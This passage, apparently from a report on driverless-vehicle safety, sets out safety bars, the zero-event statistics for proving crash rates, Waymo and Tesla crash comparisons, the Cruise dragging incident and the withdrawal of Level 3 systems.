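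Finally, the engineers run Waymo's software through the same conflicts and count both the collisions and the events in which the predicted chance of a serious injury passes a threshold. The threshold is 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians and 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The software must do at least as well as the model driver on both counts in every group of similar conflicts. It must also do so for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, where Waymo uses a quicker model driver.

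The groups prevent good results in one area from making up for bad results in another. If the software avoided far more rear-end crashes than the model driver but hit more cyclists at junctions, the release would fail even if the total looked excellent.

This test leaves out sensor failures, dangers that Waymo's own car creates, and later collisions with vehicles outside the original conflict. It also doesn't weight conflicts by how often they occur, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate. Waymo's other criteria have to cover these gaps.

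### The case for releasing early

People continue to die in ordinary crashes while a developer works to meet a strict bar. In *The Enemy of Good*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Groves (2017) used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They varied how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in the short run under nearly all of their assumptions. In the long run they found no case in which waiting saved more lives, and in some cases waiting led to hundreds of thousands more American deaths.

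A simple calculation helps explain where such large numbers come from. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10 per cent safer do a tenth of the driving. They save 400 lives a year. Once the cars are 90 per cent safer and do half the driving, they save 18,000 a year. Releasing the early cars five years sooner saves about 2,000 lives directly. If it also brings the later stage forward by five years, it saves another 90,000 or so.

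Most of the benefit therefore depends on early release making the cars improve or spread sooner. That is plausible, because a fleet in service meets rare situations that a small test fleet doesn't. But a developer can also learn from supervised cars and silent running, and the more it learns that way, the less it gains by removing the supervisor early.

### Objections to early release

A count of total deaths doesn't show who dies. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 of them pedestrians. If driverless cars changed this to 20 in cars and 60 pedestrians, the total would fall by a fifth while pedestrian deaths rose by half. The added risk would fall on people who neither chose to ride in the cars nor gained from them. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), argue that safety has to include limits on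 shifting risk to vulnerable people. A similar principle in the British draft rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

Koopman also objects that an average can hide new kinds of harm. Driverless cars don't drive drunk, but they may make mistakes that almost no sober person would make, such as driving into wet concrete or continuing to move with someone trapped underneath. One software fault can also affect every car in the fleet on the same day. He and Widen argue in their work on liability that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human one. A person who kills someone by running a red light can't defend himself by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and on their view a company couldn't defend itself by pointing to good statistics.

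Early crashes might also destroy public trust. The RAND result assumes that people keep using the cars, but a few shocking deaths could lead a government to ban them for years, and the delay might lead to more deaths than early release had prevented. It is hard to know how likely this is. The British consultation cites research by DG Cities, a British consultancy, which found that a bar above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support, though survey answers may not predict how people react to a death.

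Supporters of early release can answer that the victims of delay are just as real, even though nobody can name them. This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a weaker one for setting the bar just above the average driver. A company can require careful and competent driving, forbid extra risk to any group, and still launch long before its cars are 90 per cent safer. The company can also start with a small number of miles, which limits the harm if its predictions are wrong.

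### Removing a pilot from the cockpit

In one aviation case, the bar was equivalence with the present arrangement. Airliners fly with two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry extra crew so that pilots can rest. Manufacturers proposed extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. This differs from single-pilot flight because a second pilot remains aboard.

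The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both ideas, and the group published its results in 2025. The researchers asked whether a cruise with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as a cruise with two. They concluded that equivalent safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpit designs.

The remaining pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated with nobody beside him to notice. Nobody would cross-check his actions, and he could not easily leave the controls to use the toilet. The pilot resting in the cabin or bunk, like a Level 3 driver, might have to take over suddenly, but it would be harder for him because he might have to wake up, reach the cockpit and deal with an emergency while still groggy.

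The study did not prove that the arrangement would cause more accidents. But under an equivalence bar, whoever wants the change must show that it is as safe as the current arrangement, so uncertainty is enough to keep the second pilot at the controls. That is reasonable for airlines because two-pilot flying is already extremely safe and the main gain from the change would be lower crew costs. Waiting would therefore cause few deaths, if any. The RAND argument is much stronger for cars because ordinary driving kills so many people.

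### What the law requires

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. They require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to create no unreasonable risk (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). These requirements combine two of the four bars. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so a Level 2 car does not have to meet them.

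UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Gardner list what a manufacturer must provide:

- an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the vehicle
- a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible
- monitoring and reporting of the system's performance after release
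- equipment in the vehicle that records safety-relevant data

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules contain no single numerical pass mark. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could compare the system with a model driver, as Waymo does, or assess its behaviour, as Britain proposes. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same rule while using quite different safety standards.

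The forum adopted a UN regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation, which other countries such as the United States can base their own rules on. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, while the British government expected early 2027. The dates may differ because the two texts follow separate procedures.

Britain also requires its own approval under the Act. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. The government judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car may be approved for motorways but not for city centres. A named company must be responsible for keeping each vehicle up to the standard. The Act also allows the government to license operators of services with no responsible user aboard,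 and these operators would have to detect and deal with problems during a journey.

A car that can ask its user to take over must meet extra requirements. The alert must be noticeable to users with disabilities, the user must have enough time to prepare, and the car must drive safely in the meantime and cope if the user never responds. Other British rules, rather than the safety principles, will cover this handover.

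The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the safety principles take effect. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation would run until 9 September and that the principles would go before Parliament in 2027.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, exempt them from monitoring whether a driver is available, since there may not be one. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the states largely decide who may run a driverless service. A company with one safety bar for all its cars may therefore need to meet different legal conditions in Texas, California and London.

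### A sample bar for one service

Suppose a company wants to remove the test drivers from 50 robotaxis. The cars will serve 30 square kilometres of one city between 6 a.m. and midnight, on roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, and will not run in snow or thick fog. Human drivers on those streets at those hours have four injury crashes per million miles. The numbers below are illustrative, and another company could reasonably choose others.

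The test drivers may leave only when the service meets every condition:

1. **Overall harm.** The predicted rate of injury crashes is no more than two per million miles, half the local human average. The predicted rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone is also no more than half the human rate.
2. **Harm to each group.** The predicted injury rate for pedestrians, for cyclists, for motorcyclists and for people in other vehicles is no higher than the rate that human drivers cause on the same streets.
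3. **Sudden dangers.** In simulated conflicts that others start, the software has no more collisions and no more serious injuries than an attentive, sober model driver. This holds separately for every group of conflicts.
4. **Traffic law.** The software has no known, uncorrected fault that could make a car run a red light, enter a closed road or fail to give way to an ambulance.
5. **Safe stopping.** In every staged failure of a sensor, computer, brake or data connection, the car reaches a safe place without a person steering or braking, on board or remotely.
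6. **Obstruction.** No more than one trip in 10,000 ends with a car that staff have to retrieve, and no car blocks a tram line or fire station exit for more than two minutes.
7. **Known hazards.** Engineers have graded every open fault by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. None that could kill someone has a likelihood above "very low".
8. **Control of the fleet.** Staff can bring all 50 cars to a safe stop within ten minutes, and have practised doing so at the busiest time of day.

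Before the final tests begin, the company's safety board signs and dates these conditions, the method for calculating each rate, and the amount of evidence required. At least one voting member comes from outside the company. The board cannot trade one condition against another. If the service fails any condition, the test drivers stay until a new version passes.

Approval covers one version of the software and the first 500,000 miles, which 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would complete in about 100 days. A service that only just met the first condition would average one injury crash over that distance, compared with two for human drivers. After those miles, the board has to decide again before the fleet drives any further.

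## Measuring whether the system meets the bar

The company in the last example may remove its test drivers only if its robotaxis have no more than two injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, its 50 cars would average one injury crash every 100 days, so three months without one would be weak evidence that they meet the limit. Deaths are hundreds of times rarer than injury crashes, so measuring their rate would take far longer.

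### The zero-event rule

If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile, we should expect r × n of them in n miles. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the chance of having none:

chance of no crashes = e^(−r × n)

A tester wants a crash-free distance so long that a car with a rate of r would manage it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

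r × n = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so n ≈ 3 ÷ r

After 3/r miles without a crash, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true crash rate is below r per mile. For a limit of two injury crashes per million miles, that distance is 1.5 million miles, which would take the fleet 300 days.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to 250 million miles. The company's 50 cars would need 137 years to drive that far.

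Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are less deadly than the average driver. Showing that they are less than half as deadly takes twice the distance. Any death during the test also lengthens it, because the 3 in the rule rises to 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two.

The rule also fails many good cars. A car with half the permitted crash rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 3/r miles without a crash, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. A developer should therefore plan a longer test that tolerates a few crashes. The rule also assumes a constant crash rate, though developers keep changing their software. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them would make the results less certain, so its totals describe an average of old and new software.

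### Tesla's 3.1 million miles

Tesla's taxis drove 3.1 million miles (about 5 million kilometres) with no employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla's own safety report lists no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists for that period. In the report, Tesla also estimates how many of these events of each type human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The table applies the zero-event rule to those estimates and adds a row for deaths, at a rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles.

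| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance that average drivers would have none | Highest rate that fits Tesla's record, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 1 in 9,000 | One third |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 2% | Three quarters |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% | 6 times |
| Death | 0.04 | 96% | 80 times |

If Tesla's benchmark is fair, its cars almost certainly injure people less often than average drivers do. The record provides much weaker evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, since average drivers would probably have hit none either. It provides almost no evidence about deaths, because a car 80 times as deadly as the average driver could have produced the same record.

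There is some doubt about the benchmark because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a case in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. The human estimate has to follow the same rule, or the comparison favours Tesla. Two thirds of the miles were in Austin, where an insurers' study discussed below found 1.42 police-reported injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had 4.4 such crashes over Tesla's distance, so a record of no such crashes would still be unlikely to be luck. But if we count the SUV case, average drivers would have done as well about 7 per cent of the time, so the result just misses the 95 per cent standard.

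The federal crash reports published on 16 November 2026 are consistent with Tesla's claim but can't confirm it. They list eight crashes of Tesla's Cybercab (Soha, 2026). Four involved driverless cars moving at under 5 mph in Austin, and nobody was hurt. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, including one that crashed at 53 mph in Philadelphia, so they don't belong in the driverless record. Tesla redacted its descriptions of those four crashes.

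In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) calculates from the same federal data that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles driven. That would be worrying, but a rise in crashes of every severity doesn't establish that the cars are less safe than humans. Motorhead also counts five interventions by remote operators. Tesla's crash total includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or controlling the car, so its "driverless" miles may not all be unsupervised.

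The safety bar also includes conditions that a crash count can't test. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's taxis sped near schools without hitting anyone. The cars also drove only 113,000 miles in rain. By Tesla's own estimate, human drivers would average a third of an injury crash over that distance, so the clean record doesn't show that the cars are safe in rain.

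### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, across five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes the number of crashes these cars had and the number it would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of streets. The intervals in the table account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

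| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The interval for serious crashes is wider because it is based on only three events. Chance still can't explain reductions this large, so if they aren't real, the benchmark or the data must be wrong.

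It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have the mileage to test deaths separately. The insurers' study counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate, mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. With two, Waymo couldn't show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo counts crashes whoever caused them. Infobae describes a death in Dallas, outside the five areas, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian who was then thrown against a Waymo car.

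### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's earlier record by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with federal reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas drivers usually call the police only about more serious ones. So the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three had to agree.

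Removing duplicates, incidents on private property and crashes of cars under manual control left 736 crashes across several companies. Only 22 per cent of these were judged even possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those in 50 million miles. The table gives the rates per million miles, excluding motorways.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
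|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 per cent interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 per cent. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 per cent, with an interval of 68 to 89 per cent.

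Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, so the true rate there could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles. That range is too wide to be evidence that the car is dangerous. San Francisco had a reasonable number of crashes, and Waymo's advantage there was about half as large as in Phoenix. But the human rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If the city's streets are harder to drive, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

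The study has too few crashes to settle some important comparisons. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data are much better evidence on cyclist crashes, with nine that caused injury, compared with the 65 Waymo expected from human drivers.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The same crash record can make a car look dangerous or ordinary, depending on the human benchmark. Tesla's Austin taxis had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles, most of them with a safety monitor aboard, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* compares that rate with Tesla's estimate that people have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The article also gives a benchmark of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which makes Tesla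 look nine times worse. The first benchmark at least includes minor collisions, but Tesla's reports included hitting an animal and hitting an SUV at 2 mph.

If 22 per cent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, its supervised taxis had about three such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles. Human drivers in Austin had one every 287,000 miles, so by this estimate the taxis crashed about as often as people do. However, the 22 per cent comes from other companies, and three crashes is a very small sample.

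The figure of 500,000 miles is also based on the number of crashes, whereas a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash every 530,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The fair human figure to compare with a robotaxi company's is therefore 300,000 miles.

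NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for this, while Teoh and colleagues leave the human figures unadjusted and exclude minor robotaxi crashes instead. The table compares the human injury-crash rates that each uses, per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Human benchmark used by Waymo | Human rate found by Teoh and colleagues |
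|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

The correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but very little of it in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is five times the lower human rate, largely because Waymo weights it towards the crowded districts where its cars drive most. The weighting is sensible, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown, but it makes Waymo's claimed 90 per cent reduction in the city depend heavily on a model. Even against the lower human rate, Waymo's cars had about half as many injury crashes as human drivers, so the existence of a reduction is much more certain than its size.

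Drivers usually crash less often per mile on motorways than on city streets, so a benchmark that includes motorways makes a city taxi look worse than it is. Both Waymo and the IIHS exclude motorways. Neither could adjust for time of day, because official mileage figures aren't broken down that way. Human drivers crash more often late at night, and 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night than human drivers do, the comparison favours human drivers.

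Robotaxis are newer and better equipped than the average car, so critics cited by Infobae suspect that comparisons between them mostly measure the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested a related explanation, the age of the car, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain only a little of the difference, at least in this study, which Waymo helped conduct.

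The objection is stronger against Tesla's figures for cars that their owners supervise. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that Tesla compared these cars with a much older national fleet, and compared crashes that set off airbags with a federal rate that included much milder crashes. Tesla says it chose a federal sample of tow-away crashes because this came closest to its own definition of a major collision. But a car can need towing after a crash too mild to set off an airbag.

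Fewer people can be injured when a robotaxi crashes with nobody inside. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, and 81 per cent of the crashes with empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent when someone was aboard. This explains part of the fall in injuries but not the fall in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted by Fortune (2026), objects that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent human one. Empty driving matters here too, because a passenger's ten-mile trip might require five more miles with nobody aboard. With 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than a human driver, the robotaxi would still have about half as many per trip.

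Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so the IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Overstating the miles would lower the crash rate by the same factor. To erase the 68 per cent difference, Waymo would have had to drive 16 million miles and claim 50 million, which seems unlikely for a large taxi service. But a smaller exaggeration could account for a smaller difference, and most other companies publish too little data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring, and the institute's researchers want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of supervision.

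All these comparisons are with the average driver. Nobody has a good count of the miles careful drivers cover, so the data can't directly show whether a system meets the "careful and competent" bar. If such drivers crashed half as often as average, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 64 per cent.

### Why supervised miles are weak evidence

A company that still has test drivers usually can't estimate its driverless crash rate from its supervised one, because it doesn't know how many of the software's errors the drivers catch. Suppose a test fleet has one injury crash per million miles. The driverless rate would be two per million if the drivers prevent half the crashes that the software would otherwise have, and 100 per million if they prevent 99 per cent.

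Electrek makes this point about Tesla's monitored taxis, whose staff presumably prevented some crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, and the supervised figure pooled several companies. But anyone relying on that figure would have made the same prediction for Waymo and Cruise.

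Counting interventions seems more promising, because each one might be a crash that the employee prevented. California makes companies report disengagements, in which the software hands over control or the test driver takes it. Chen and Shladover consider the requirement too imprecise to produce uniform reports. A cautious driver may take over at the first sign of trouble, when another would wait to see whether the car copes. Chen and Shladover also cite an analysis by Song and others, in which only 68 per cent of disengagements came in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision.

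A company might report that its cars now go 20,000 miles between interventions instead of 10,000. The software may have improved, or the company may have moved the cars to easier streets. The test drivers may also have become complacent and stopped catching errors, which would make testing more dangerous even though the figure improved.

Interventions are still useful for finding faults. Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not touched the controls, separate needless takeovers from those that prevented crashes, and estimate the harm each crash would have caused. A comparison over time is more convincing if the routes, drivers and rules for intervening stay the same.

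The choice of route can mislead too. Understanding Robots describes how Zoox, another robotaxi company, runs a free service in San Francisco that takes most riders only between its storefront and about a dozen chosen destinations. A perfect record on those trips might not extend to the rest of the city.

### What simulation and replay add

A test car may drive for months before a child runs out from behind a van. Simulated conflicts, like those in Waymo's collision avoidance tests, can reproduce that situation a thousand times in an afternoon. Engineers can also repeat them with every new version of the software, which partly solves the problem that earlier road miles were driven by earlier versions.

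Waymo also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. According to Waymo, the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. Chen and Shladover report that the simulated car avoided every crash or made it less severe, except where another vehicle hit it from behind, and that it avoided all 20 crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

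This gives some evidence about deaths long before a fleet has driven 250 million miles. But 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The sample also includes only crashes that human drivers caused or failed to avoid. Driving sober and within the speed limit is enough to avoid many of them, but the sample can't include mistakes that only software makes.

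Waymo's driverless cars had no reported injuries in their first million miles. At the human injury rate that the IIHS found, average drivers would have had a 23 per cent chance of doing the same. So the miles alone weren't conclusive, and Waymo (2023) presented them together with the fatal-crash replays and its collision avoidance tests. That was reasonable because the methods have different weaknesses. The cars had driven few real miles, and the simulated dangers, though numerous, might not have been realistic. If the results had disagreed, Waymo would have had good reason to suspect the simulator.

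### The order of the evidence

Before it removes the first test driver, a company cannot prove that its cars rarely kill people, because the proof requires driverless miles. But it can collect the evidence in an order that exposes few people until it has ruled out the largest risks.

1. **Before driving without supervision,** the company tests the software in simulated conflicts, replays old crashes and stages failures of sensors, computers and brakes. It compares the simulator's predictions with what happens on the track and the road.
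2. **With test drivers aboard,** it looks for faults on the streets it plans to serve and simulates the outcome of each intervention, until new kinds of dangerous fault have become rare.
3. **With a small driverless fleet,** it checks for disaster. Cars ten times as likely as human drivers to be in an injury crash would average three such crashes in 80,000 miles, which 50 cars drive in 16 days. A few weeks are therefore enough to expose a terrible system, though not to approve a good one.
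4. **As the fleet grows,** it tests progressively rarer and more serious outcomes.

The table shows how long the fourth step takes if no event occurs and each car drives 100 miles a day. The first three human rates come from Waymo and the last from Teoh and colleagues.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed to show a lower rate | Time for 50 cars | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
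| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5 months | 8 days |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 1 year | 19 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 8 years | 5 months |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million | 74 years | 4 years |

A company with 50 cars can realistically complete the tests in the first two rows. It then has to decide whether low rates of injury and airbag deployment, together with the simulations, justify a fleet large enough for the third. It should expand the fleet in stages, because 1,000 cars with an undiscovered fault could do a lot of harm in the eight days they would need to complete the first test.

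Until the last row is complete, the company has to use less severe crashes to estimate the risk of death. On these benchmarks, roughly one in ten serious crashes by human drivers is fatal, but the share may be different for software. Software could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. Reviewers should therefore examine every serious crash and near miss individually to see whether a slightly different speed or position would have killed someone.

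## Deciding when to return to a lower level

A company keeps learning about its cars after it removes the test drivers, and some of what it learns may be a reason to put them back. Four problems can justify demotion, the return to a level with more human control. Each needs its own test, and demotion solves some of them better than others.

| Problem | How to test for it | When going back helps |
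|---|---|---|
| The system is unsafe | Look for faults that could recur, and compare the rate of harm with the safety bar | If a person can catch the failures |
| The supervisor cannot do the job | Stage failures and count how many he misses | If the lower level gives him more to do |
| People are losing a skill that the fallback depends on | Measure how well they work without the machine, at regular intervals | If regular practice restores the skill |
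| The higher level is not worth its cost | Compare what users gain with what they and the maker pay | If the lower level does most of what users wanted |

### Cruise

In August 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, drove through a green light in San Francisco and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had allowed the company 300 driverless cars in the city, and after the crash it halved that number, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). This partial demotion limited how many people the cars could hurt but did not make each car safer.

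On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs what happened next, drawing on an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, braked hard and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. About 0.05 seconds later, it set off again. The software had lost track of her and mistaken the frontal collision for a side one, and it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane after a side collision. The car dragged her 20 feet before its wheels slipped so much that it stopped. She survived with severe injuries.

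The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, as a Level 4 car must, so the fault was in the fallback itself. Remote staff in Arizona couldn't have stopped the car, because it moved off without waiting for their reply. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. That is plausible, since an attentive driver would have felt the impact and had almost two seconds to take over while the car braked. The driver would have been less likely to prevent the collision itself, which came 0.78 seconds after the woman entered the car's lane.

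Cruise kept its cars on the road. Its leaders cited the fleet's overall safety record and called the crash an "extremely rare event". An overall record can show that cars crash less often than human drivers do, but the dragging had exposed a fault that any car running the same software could repeat. That was reason enough to stop the fleet until engineers had fixed the fault.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service, with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so Cruise had to return from driverless operation to supervised testing. The DMV acted partly because it judged that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to the misrepresentation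 than to the crash, because Cruise's staff had briefed officials without mentioning the dragging.

Cruise later published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm found that staff had played or tried to play the full video, that poor internet connections had probably disrupted it in three of the meetings, and that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Even by the firm's account, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings and nobody raised it.

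Cruise then went further than the DMV had required and paused all its driving nationwide, including manual driving. It changed the software, issued a recall and lost its chief executive. In April, Cruise (2024) announced that it would restart at the lowest level, with people driving its cars manually. In May the cars began driving themselves in Phoenix with safety drivers, which Cruise called "a critical validation phase". Fortune (2024) reported in October that limited driverless testing had restarted in Houston. According to S&P Global, Cruise had also raised its safety target from beating the average driver to being "better than a role-model driver".

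Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service after a safety failure led to its demotion. In December 2024, while Cruise was still trying to recover, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo had moved ahead during the year Cruise earned no fares. A developer planning a driverless launch should therefore set aside enough money to survive a long demotion.

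### The withdrawal of Level 3

Three carmakers have withdrawn or shelved Level 3 systems.

| System | Top speed | Price | What happened | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Low speeds at first | Never on sale | Shelved in 2025 | "Very limited" market |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | €5,110 | Dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 | Too little demand to make a profit |
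| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | From €5,000 before tax in 2022 | Left out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026 | Weak demand and high production costs |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, United States | 40 mph (64 km/h) | $2,500 a year | Left out of the updated S-Class in 2026 | State-by-state certification and too little value to customers |

Stellantis shelved its system six months after describing it as "ready for deployment". Ramseth, in *Stellantis pauses launch of automated driving tech*, notes that people familiar with the decision also mentioned high costs and technological challenges to Reuters. In the table, BMW's price and reason come from BMWBlog. Drive Pilot's launch price comes from Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022), and the reasons for its withdrawal in the United States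 come from WardsAuto.

Buyers could rarely use the systems they had paid for. Edmunds' *First Drive* lists the conditions for the American version of Drive Pilot: a mapped, divided highway, a speed below 40 mph, another vehicle close ahead, clear lane markings, daylight, and no rain or dust. Drive Pilot also couldn't change lanes, which Mercedes's Level 2 system could. BMW's system didn't work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C. Suppose an American commuter met all the conditions for half an hour on 100 days a year. At $2,500 a year, he would pay $50 for each hour he could look away from the road. If he met them for ten hours a year, he would pay $250.

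BMW's Level 2 replacement costs €1,450 in the iX3 and recognises traffic lights, so it can help on far more of a journey, though the driver has to keep watching the road.

None of the three companies blamed a crash or a failed takeover. This doesn't show that Level 3 is safe, because a carmaker has little reason to criticise a system its customers still use. Few cars had the system, and they could use it only in slow traffic. By the zero-event rule, even a million miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate was below three per million miles. The withdrawals are therefore good evidence that the first Level 3 products were unprofitable, but almost no evidence about their safety. However, Fortune (2021) reported that BMW had earlier postponed Level 3 for its iX "citing safety concerns".

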